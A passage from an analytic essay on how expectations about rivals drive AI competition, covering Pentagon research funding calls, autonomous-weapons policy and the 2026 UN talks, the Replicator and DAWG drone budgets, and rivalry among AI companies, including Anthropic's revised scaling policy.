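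Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such strategies can lock a country into pursuing them, because leaders who have made and funded bold promises are under pressure to keep them. This is the promise–requirement cycle at the level of a state. In the Pentagon's AI strategy, for example, officials warned that failing to adopt AI would leave the country with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". Bareis's later dissertation, *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (2025), describes governments as both victims and perpetrators of hype.

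A close reading of strategies can show how governments justified spending, but not that the justification caused the spending. The sample also leaves out the 2016 White House reports, so it can't show whether China copied them. The French and German documents make much the same argument, although neither country was in a military contest with China like the American one, so Chinese and American officials need not have learned it from each other.

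### What the Pentagon asked scientists to build

Governments write national strategies for the public, but they use calls for research proposals to tell scientists what work they will fund. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied the calls that the Pentagon issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They downloaded 46,175 calls from a federal grants website, kept the 9,292 from the Pentagon, and narrowed these to 7,187 PDF documents. They made the collection searchable, used software to group repeated calls and sort passages by topic, and read selected documents closely. They did not try to measure how common each theme was.

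They found a recurring pattern they call "one small problem". Officials praise a method's success, mention something it cannot yet do, and offer money to fix it, so an unfulfilled promise can become a reason for further research. In a 2021 funding call, for instance, officials praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) at games like chess and Go, but questioned whether it would work on practical problems.

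Officials' view of AI in these documents changed abruptly. In 2017 and 2018 they wrote of deep learning's "crippling fragility", and in several calls they told applicants not to use it. From about 2020 they increasingly treated AI as inevitable. In a 2020 call for social science, they wrote that the world was "in a race to develop and deploy these technologies", whether or not AI capabilities brought power. They treated the race itself as sufficient reason to spend, as NSCAI did when it argued for "ubiquitous" AI.

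When Wang and Hu were urging China to catch up, some of the Pentagon's own research managers did not trust deep learning, so the United States was not as uniformly confident a leader as the Chinese view suggested. The whole department did not share these doubts, since Project Maven was already using deep learning.

In February 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, asked for technologies to increase "lethality in an era of eroding dominance", wording that almost repeated Hagel's 2014 memo. Widder and colleagues object that American military spending in 2023 exceeded that of the next ten countries combined. But a country can spend the most and still lose an advantage in a particular region.

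Widder and colleagues are open critics of American militarism, and they studied what officials asked for rather than the contracts officials awarded. They are right that officials often gave no evidence for their forecasts, but a forecast without evidence can still be correct. For example, they criticise the prediction, in a 2021 call for proposals, that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years, but AI agents were doing so by 2026.

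### Whether this was an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who works at CNAS, argued that there was no AI arms race but that it was dangerous to believe in one. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rival states. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or roughly 0.7% of the total. Scharre concluded that this was far too little to count as an arms race.

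Wallace's test suits AI less well than battleships because spending on AI could double every year without much effect on a $700 billion budget. Analysts also disagree about what to count. Widder and colleagues put the Pentagon's 2024 request for AI research and testing at $1.8 billion, well below Bloomberg's figure for 2020. Yet they also report that AI spending nearly tripled from 2022 to 2023. Scharre gives no comparable figure for China. He also leaves out private investment, which makes up most AI investment, because little of it pays for weapons, but armed forces can later adopt what companies have built.

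He thought "security dilemma" was a better description, and he saw two main dangers. One was that each side would automate more of its forces to keep up with the other, until battles moved too fast for people to control. The other was that fear of falling behind would lead armed forces to deploy systems before testing them properly, trading safety for speed, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The Osprey shows that deadlines can lead to skipped tests, but its deadlines came from the budget process, not a foreign rival.

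Scharre wanted governments to test AI thoroughly, to explain publicly why safety matters, and to avoid calling the competition an arms race. He praised NSCAI for including a chapter on the risks of AI in warfare alongside its calls for faster adoption. The commission expected Russia and China to test their systems less rigorously than the United States. If American officials believe that, they may feel pressure to cut their own testing, even though the commission recommended the opposite.

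Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the competition was "clearly not an arms race". He put AI at about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, relying on a Bloomberg analysis that was then a couple of years old. He said the Pentagon would not be spending so much more on fighter jets if AI were really its top priority. He described an "adoption competition" in which both countries have roughly the same technology and the advantage goes to the armed forces that learn to use it well. He thought a lead of six to twelve months in the laboratory meant little when the US military was at least five years behind in using AI.

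His argument about spending needs newer figures in 2026, and his argument about adoption depends on how slowly the Pentagon adopts AI. If the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy speeds up adoption, a lead of a few months in the laboratory could start to matter.

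## Autonomous weapons and the argument that rivals will build them

By March 2019, when few autonomous weapons existed, some senior American military and defence leaders were already arguing that rivals might force the United States to build them. Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, wrote in its *Defense Primer* (2019) that, according to these leaders, the country "may be compelled to develop" such weapons if "potential U.S. adversaries" chose to do so. She added that the weapons "generally do not yet exist" and that the United States was not developing any.

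### How the sentence changed

The sentence was still in the paper's fifteenth version in March 2026, but Sayler had changed some of its words and much of the text around it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), updated that December, still referred to the rivals as "potential U.S. adversaries". By November 2021, the *Defense Primer* (2021) used the phrase "U.S. competitors" instead. Read literally, the new wording covers more countries, because a country can compete with the United States without being a likely enemy. But the change is probably less important than it looks, because the Pentagon had called China a strategic competitor since 2018, and in the same 2021 paper Sayler still suggested that Congress ask how far "potential U.S. adversaries" were developing the weapons. She may just have been following official usage.

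Sayler's account of the American arsenal changed more. In May 2023 the Congressional Research Service (2023) still told Congress that the country did not have autonomous weapons. In February 2024 the Congressional Research Service (2024) said only that the country was "not known to currently have" them. According to the *Defense Primer* (2026), senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing such weapons or has already developed them. They are still on record as saying that the United States may be compelled to develop them if a rival chooses to. In 2019 Sayler suggested that Congress consider whether the rules would be adequate "if the United States chooses to develop" the weapons, and in 2026 she suggested it consider whether to "slow or accelerate" the country's own development of them.

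In neither year did she cite evidence of what any rival was building. She listed that as another question for Congress.

A policy of building autonomous weapons only if the rival does could in principle keep both sides from starting, if China had the same policy and each government could see what the other was doing. But the difference between a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that attacks without it may be only software, which a satellite cannot photograph. Each government therefore has to guess what the other is building, and because the United States is silent about these weapons, Chinese planners have little reason to make a low estimate. This resembles the case in Roussel and colleagues' model where both states race because each expects the other to.

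### What American policy allows

American policy does not require the United States to wait for a rival to build these weapons first, though the sentence may give that impression. The policy is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued in November 2012. As of March 2026, the Pentagon had last updated it in January 2023.

The directive requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has explained that what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then selects its own targets, without anyone steering it or approving each shot.

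The firmer requirements concern testing and approval:

- Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator.
- If the weapon's behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, they must test it again.
- Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it.

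The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". Claims about rivals could help justify a waiver, because news that an enemy already has a weapon is an obvious way to show urgency. Congress has so far responded by demanding information. In three successive annual defence acts, it required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify Congress of any waiver. These reports go to congressional committees, so they may do little to reassure the Chinese government.

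The directive also doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles. It classifies a missile that homes in on a target chosen by a person as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous, even if nobody can call the missile back.

### Why vague definitions are useful

Governments can disagree about whether a rival has autonomous weapons partly because they disagree about what the term means. In 2022, Thomas Christian Bächle and Jascha Bareis published a study of how China and the United States use the term. They examined public documents, including the two governments' submissions to the UN weapons talks and their ministries' military AI strategies and position papers. They read these as messages to other states and to audiences at home, and asked what sociotechnical imaginary each government was promoting and what kind of power it claimed to be.

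Bächle and Bareis first compared three ways of defining autonomous weapons. One is by how independent the machine is, but independence comes in degrees. Another is by how much control a person keeps, but an automatic border gun that returns fire already raises the same problem as a more sophisticated machine. The most recent is by whether the weapon can select and attack targets by itself. This definition is also open to dispute, because "selecting" may mean telling a soldier from a civilian or may include planning a whole operation. Weapons called autonomous range from landmines to humanoid robot soldiers. Bächle and Bareis thought that fully autonomous weapons beyond human control were still mostly a conceptual possibility.

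The main finding is that both governments benefit from this confusion. A government that defines autonomous weapons loosely can display its military AI to deter rivals, leave them unsure what it has, and still present itself as a responsible power. Loose definitions also make it harder to agree on common rules, because negotiators cannot restrict a weapon they have not defined.

China's 2018 paper for the UN talks applied the term "autonomous weapons" only to weapons with five features, including that nobody can stop them once they start, that they kill regardless of the target, and that they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons without giving up anything it was likely to build. The American definition is much broader, but American policy does not prohibit the weapons it covers.

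Bächle and Bareis's reading of the documents shows that vagueness was convenient, but not that officials chose it for that reason. Their own survey of definitions suggests a simpler explanation, that the weapons are hard to define. Both could be true, since officials who found the weapons hard to define would have had little incentive to settle on a definition.

### The UN talks in 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. Decisions need consensus, so one country can block them. An expert group finished three years of work on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The group's draft text had proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". ThePrint reported in March that Russia and the United States opposed new binding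 rules because they considered existing law sufficient.

The member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. According to Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that supported a binding agreement, including some outside the convention. The group's director said about a dozen countries were opposed. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

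Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, but the diplomats did not mention China.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the text over the last two days. The text began as a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were still discussing whether to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and by half past three they had been removed. An hour later, the negotiators announced that countries would "elaborate" an instrument, which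 might or might not be binding, and that experts would report in 2028. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the news reports agree on the outcome.

Neither Russia nor the United States based its official case on what the other would build. But as long as one military power can block a treaty, officials in every other country can truthfully say that a rival remains free to develop these weapons. Løvold wants supporters to pursue a treaty elsewhere, as earlier campaigners did with anti-personnel landmines. A majority could then agree on rules without Russia's consent, but the rules would bind only the countries that joined. The main military powers stayed out of the landmine treaty.

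### Replicator and the budget that followed

The Pentagon's best-known attempt to buy autonomous systems in large numbers began with a different claim about China. On 28 August 2023 it launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones by August 2025. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, described China's advantage as "mass: more ships, more missiles, more forces", according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). This claim was easier to check than most claims about foreign AI because it described China's existing forces and didn't depend on a prediction that China would soon field autonomous weapons. China did have more warships than any other country.

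The idea was to spread American strength over so many cheap machines that China could not destroy them all and would have to fire expensive missiles at cheap targets. The Pentagon called the drones "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. It also called them autonomous, which did not necessarily mean that they would choose whom to attack. Hicks's examples included sensor networks and supply vehicles. The Pentagon kept most details secret but confirmed that it had chosen some armed drones, including AeroVironment's Switchblade 600.

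The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes to Replicator for fiscal 2023. It secured another $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. These were small sums for a department that spends more than $800 billion a year. Some members of Congress complained that they could not find out what the Pentagon was buying with the money.

By the deadline the armed forces had received hundreds of drones instead of thousands. Officials told MeriTalk that this was major progress and that thousands more were on contract. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion article, blames the slow progress on unreliable funding and the lack of a permanent office. The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). A separate task force had already taken over Replicator's second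 project, on defences against small drones.

The Pentagon then requested $54.6 billion for DAWG for fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million in 2026, a 24,070% increase according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). That percentage probably exaggerates the growth, because some of the money may pay for work that used to appear in other budgets. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request covered "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance.

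Congress had also not provided most of the money by late November 2026. Only $1 billion was in the regular budget request. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. On 23 November, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" to pass the bill (Beinart 2026, *Coons*).

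The regular defence bill might replace part of the money. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the Senate version moves nearly $69 billion of planned one-time spending into the regular budget, and drones are among its priorities. The committee argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not produce the progress it wanted.

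Replicator missed its target, but this did not discredit the idea behind it, because critics mostly blamed the Pentagon's purchasing system. Supporters could therefore treat the shortfall as a reason to spend more and buy faster. China's response is less clear. Chinese companies already dominated the world market for small drones before 2023, so Replicator cannot have started the Chinese industry, though it may have given the Chinese armed forces another reason to use that industry.

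### Ukraine and the case for battlefield need

Ukraine is the strongest evidence that actual rivals, rather than imagined ones, can drive this technology, because its engineers were responding to an army already in their country. Russia invaded in February 2022 with larger forces, and Ukraine used cheap drones to compensate. Observers estimate that it used as many as 10,000 drones a month, according to the Congressional Research Service's paper on Replicator.

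The same pressure pushed them towards autonomy. Both armies jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots. One remedy is software that tracks a target the pilot has picked, so that the drone can complete its attack after losing contact. A unit losing drones to jamming would want this whatever it believed about foreign ambitions.

But a drone of this kind is semi-autonomous under the American directive, because a person selected the target. Activists say armed drones that can strike independently have been used in a few places, but ABC News reported in November 2026 that they were not yet widely used. Jamming led engineers to build drones that can do without the link to the operator, but also to protect that link without AI. From 2024 Russian units flew many drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect, and Ukrainian units followed.

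The two sides in Ukraine also misjudged each other less than the rivals in the earlier cases did, because soldiers could take apart crashed drones and engineers could copy the parts that worked. In the Richardson model, the overestimate b was small but the reaction k was very strong, so the two sides still raced. Better intelligence might have prevented much of the American missile build-up after Sputnik, but it would not have stopped this race.

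Other governments used Ukraine's experience to predict how drones would perform in wars that had not happened. American officials said from the start that Replicator drew on lessons from Ukraine. But most Ukrainian attack drones fly a few tens of kilometres, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest and many American bases are much farther from Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service therefore suggested that Congress ask whether Replicator's drones had the range for the Pacific and could cope with its weather. Ukraine was good evidence that cheap drones could hold back a larger army on land, but officials still had to assume that such drones would work against a navy.

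Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth drew a broader lesson from Ukraine on 30 September 2026, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that he hopes to establish by 1 October 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the lesson is "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that armed forces need a system built to adapt. This lesson applies more easily to the Pacific because it is about how quickly an organisation learns, but it is also general enough to support almost any reform. Money to start the command depends on the same doubtful reconciliation bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

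Companies had a stake in the lesson too. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, was a guest at Hegseth's speech. The Pentagon had chosen Anduril's drones for Replicator, and Hegseth named Luckey as a co-director of Project Meridian, a new study of future warfare.

Taiwan's government began recruiting commercial drone makers in 2022 after studying Ukraine's methods, and Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 drew heavily on the war in Ukraine in calling for more uncrewed and autonomous systems. But adoption has been slower than speeches suggest. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its 2027 statement that the American armed forces had applied the lessons of recent battlefields slowly and incompletely.

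Officials who expect rivals to build autonomous weapons have a better case now than they did in 2019. Russian forces have fought in Ukraine for years under conditions that favor autonomy, and Chinese officers can study that war just as American officers can. But officials cannot learn from the war whether China would take the final step of letting machines choose their targets, or whether it would do so if the United States held back.

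### Whether campaigners made the weapons look inevitable

Opponents of autonomous weapons have also predicted that countries will build them. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by thousands of AI researchers, warning that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons. In his manifesto, Karp starts from much the same expectation about rivals but concludes that Americans should build the weapons, whereas the signatories concluded that governments should ban them.

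In 2017 the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down politicians and students. Paul Scharre objected that the film made the threat look more certain than it was. He doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones to kill civilians, and thought people would find ways to defend themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had helped make the film, and several colleagues replied that the danger was real and that a treaty could prevent mass production.

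Bächle and Bareis share some of Scharre's concern. They argue that journalism, science fiction and the phrase "killer robots" have spread a particular idea of what these weapons can do and made the debate more urgent. Someone who believes the weapons will soon be available, cheap and effective, but doubts that a treaty would work, might well decide that their own country needs them. In Horowitz's survey experiment, support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, which suggests how this could happen.

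There is much less evidence that it did happen. Carter signed the Pentagon's directive in November 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began the following April, so the campaign cannot have created the Pentagon's interest. Hicks justified Replicator by citing Chinese forces and the war in Ukraine, and Hegseth cited Ukraine to justify his new command, so neither needed a campaign film to make the case. In Biggs's terms, the first link is weak, since nothing shows that officials bought these weapons because they believed the campaigners.

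The more plausible harm is to the campaign's own aims. If the public pictures an autonomous weapon as an unstoppable machine that hunts people by itself, a government can condemn that machine while it develops more modest ones. China's 2018 definition closely matches this picture. Campaigners have since put more emphasis on weapons already in use. After the Geneva talks, the director of Stop Killer Robots said armed forces were already deploying AI in targeting, according to Løvold. Such examples are easier to check than a film about the future, but they make it harder to argue that governments can still prevent these weapons.

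The campaigners wanted their forecast to be what Merton called a suicidal prophecy, a warning that proves false because people act on it. Eleven years after the open letter, governments had neither agreed on a treaty nor fielded autonomous weapons on the scale the campaigners had predicted.

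## Competition among AI companies, 2015 to 2026

The companies that now lead in AI grew out of the same argument about rivals. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 because they expected Google to build AGI and wanted someone else to build it first. Anthropic's founders later argued that a company worried about safety had to be among the leaders. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, partly because they fear falling behind one another. Much of what the founders expected from the technology has come true.

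### What OpenAI's founders expected of DeepMind

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and from the company's replies to him. The collection is incomplete, and OpenAI chose the emails in its replies to support its case. But the founders wrote the emails at the time, so the collection is better evidence of their expectations than later interviews.

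The rival Altman and Musk had in mind was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind's founders said openly that they wanted to build AGI, but Altman and Musk knew much less about how close they were. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success within two or three years was probably more than 10%, though perhaps not more than 50%. He added that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". In the Richardson model, this means deliberately choosing a positive b. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, answered the same day that nobody could build such an AI yet because the key ideas were missing.

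The founders also feared what DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, would do with AGI. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* calls him a huge theme of the documents in the case. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which all of them thought Hassabis might create. They objected that the company structure Musk was demanding would let him become the dictator. The published emails contain little evidence about what Hassabis wanted. The founders may have been mirror-imaging, since they were arguing over who would control AGI.

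### How the fear of Google became a budget

Google's resources affected OpenAI's plans before OpenAI had launched. In November 2015, Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, because a smaller figure would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. According to Fortune (2024), the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his staff, and the next day OpenAI increased each founding member's salary by $100,000.

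Computing power soon cost more than staff. In July 2017 Sutskever asked to increase OpenAI's supply of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, from 600 to 5,000. He estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not compete seriously with Google under its funding model. By December 2018 Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of mattering compared with Google unless it changed dramatically, and he thought it needed billions of dollars a year.

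OpenAI's leaders created a for-profit company in March 2019 that capped investors' returns. They said in a draft announcement that computing investment across the field was growing exponentially, so they had to grow faster than planned. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. This was a promise–requirement cycle. The founders had promised to build AGI safely before Google did, and keeping that promise came to require the best results each year, then thousands of chips, and then investors. Musk's warning was partly self-defeating, because OpenAI found the money and became a serious rival to Google.

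OpenAI's founders knew that a race could be dangerous. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote in January 2018. In a draft charter that April, they promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Typically, they would do this when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge which rivals were careful enough to help. But the founders also wrote in the draft that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

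Google's response became visible after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and built chatbots, but the company had been slow to release them. Its managers reportedly declared a "code red". The company released a rival chatbot within months and merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023. In February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. He was knowingly provoking a rival, so his part was not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Biggs's sense.

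Altman's 2015 claim that AI would "happen anyway" is closer to a self-fulfilling prophecy, though it was not false to begin with. Google was already working towards AGI, and OpenAI made Google move faster. Nobody can now test whether AI on this scale would have happened without Altman, because he helped to bring it about.

### Why Anthropic's founders wanted to lead

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's theory, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), was that if its staff built AI carefully and published their safety methods, competitors would copy them to attract employees and customers. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in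 the practice.

Amodei is describing his own company's success, and outsiders can't easily check the story about recruits. He also concedes the main difficulty, which is that the strategy works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Anthropic made a blunter case to investors in a 2023 fundraising document that TechCrunch obtained. It predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University had made nearly the same argument about armies. Anthropic's prediction had not come true by November 2026, when Epoch AI, a research group, rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models about level on its combined index of tests. Chinese developers were only some months behind. Training on American models' outputs had helped them, though how much is disputed.

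OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google, and Anthropic's wanted to influence everyone else, but both plans required adding another leading AI laboratory. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra team usually makes disaster more likely. Anthropic's founders could reply that the model's teams all have the same values, whereas their team was joining to be more careful than the others. This reply holds only if the company stays more careful even when caution puts it at a disadvantage.

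### How Moore's law helped chipmakers keep pace

Karpathy and Sutskever based their case for spending on an expectation about computing power. The computer industry already had a famous one. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chipmaker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling about every two years.

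The chip industry later came to use Moore's law as a schedule. Different companies make the lenses, chemicals, design software and factories that a new generation of chips needs, and none of them wants to be ready years before the others. From the early 1990s American chipmakers published a joint roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade. Engineers listed what each part of the industry would have to achieve by which year and marked the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. Suppliers then worked on those problems because they expected customers to need the solutions by those dates.

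Competition put more pressure on chipmakers to keep to the roadmap. A company that believed its rivals would meet it had to do the same or sell worse chips, and in the 1990s firms got ahead of the roadmap. Moore said in 1996 that his law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy. By Biggs's definition it was more like a convention, because the engineers knew that their own plans were keeping it true.

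Shared expectations did not always come true, though, even when a whole industry planned around them. Chipmakers also expected clock speeds to keep rising, and Intel talked of reaching 10 gigahertz around 2011. But the chips got too hot. Intel cancelled its fastest planned designs in 2004, when its processors still ran at under 4 gigahertz, and the industry put several processors on each chip instead.

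### Whether scaling laws played the same part

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* with colleagues at OpenAI. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured the loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When they gave a model more computing power C, and used it efficiently, the loss L fell along a smooth curve:

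L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times as much. But small falls in loss had accompanied large gains in what models could do. Companies could also use the curve to test their methods on cheap models before paying for an expensive one.

The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues described relates a model's performance to the computing used to train it. Unlike Moore's law, it has no timetable. The relationship does not depend on anyone's belief in it, but how fast companies increase computing does. The expectation that resembles Moore's law is that competitors will train a much larger model next year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, far faster than Moore's law alone could provide. Companies made up most of the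 difference by buying more chips and running them for longer.

AI companies have no joint roadmap, and they keep their largest training runs secret. Chip designers, power companies and builders still have to guess what AI companies will want in three years. A public forecast of growth helps these suppliers invest, and their investment makes the growth possible.

Sutskever believed in the importance of computing power before the measurements. In his July 2017 email, he wrote that enough hardware would lead researchers to the right algorithms. He expected that within three years AI would completely solve robotics, prove a long-standing theorem, consistently win programming contests and hold convincing conversations. Almost none of this had happened by July 2020, but by late 2026 everything except the robotics clearly had. His estimate that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware was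 much too low. Google's parent company spent about nine times that amount on capital projects in 2025 alone.

Kaplan and colleagues gave this belief the credibility that Joly considers necessary for a promise to succeed, because an executive could now show investors a graph. But the graph was about predicting text, and the claim that the same curve leads to AGI or to profits was still an expectation.

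### The fear of investing too little

In July 2024 investors asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, about the cost of AI. He said the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he saw more risk in being too slow.

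The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from their companies' annual reports and, for 2026, from plans the companies gave investors in January and February of that year.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48 | 78 | 128 | about 200 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 175–185 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 115–135 |
| Microsoft (years ending in June) | 28 | 44 | 65 | no annual figure |

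Together the four spent about $136 billion in 2023 and $356 billion in 2025. These totals include some spending on warehouses and offices but leave out Microsoft's long leases, which would bring its 2025 total to about $88 billion.

Like the depositor in a bank run, and like Wohlstetter, Pichai thought that waiting was the worse mistake. His case was stronger because Google could use the data centres for other work if demand for AI disappointed. But the argument sets no upper limit, since it supports spending more whether the company already spends $50 billion a year or $180 billion.

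Amazon, Microsoft and Google built data centres partly out of fear of rivals, but they also told investors that customers wanted more computing than the companies could supply. In the Richardson model, this unmet demand is a large domestic push g, and the companies would have built many data centres even without competitors.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

A company can also keep up with rivals by promising less caution. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards that more dangerous models would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

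On 24 February 2026 it replaced this with a policy that separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, so they made a weak case for action by others. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but longer laboratory trials gave unclear results and were out of date when they finished.
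- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- One company might find the strictest safeguards impossible alone. RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Unlike these, the policy itself is mainly about a competitor's behaviour. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, they would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The policy acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for.

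Anthropic gave up a commitment because of what it expected rivals to do. The case for acting early is weaker here than it was for missiles, which take years to build, because a company can rewrite a policy in weeks. Anthropic said it preferred to admit the problem openly before its models reached the higher levels, rather than define the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. It will delay if it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon have one. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all those with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe. It makes no such promise for the case that worries it most, where several companies are close together and one is careless. Like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues'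 model, it is cautious only when its lead allows. Companies keep their work secret, so clear evidence about a rival will often be hard to get.

Anthropic's earlier policy had influenced other companies. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the 2023 version. If a strict policy can spread, a looser one probably can too. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" in which weaker commitments speed up development, which then encourages companies to weaken them further. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that AI companies in general were retreating from their commitments. Anthropic did not start the retreat, since OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system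 without similar protections.

According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. If both meant it, they were in the same position as the two states in Roussel and colleagues' model, which would rather pause together but each fear being the only one to pause.

### The statement of November 2026 and the pause that followed

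Critics said that Anthropic had broken its word. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he believed that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety.

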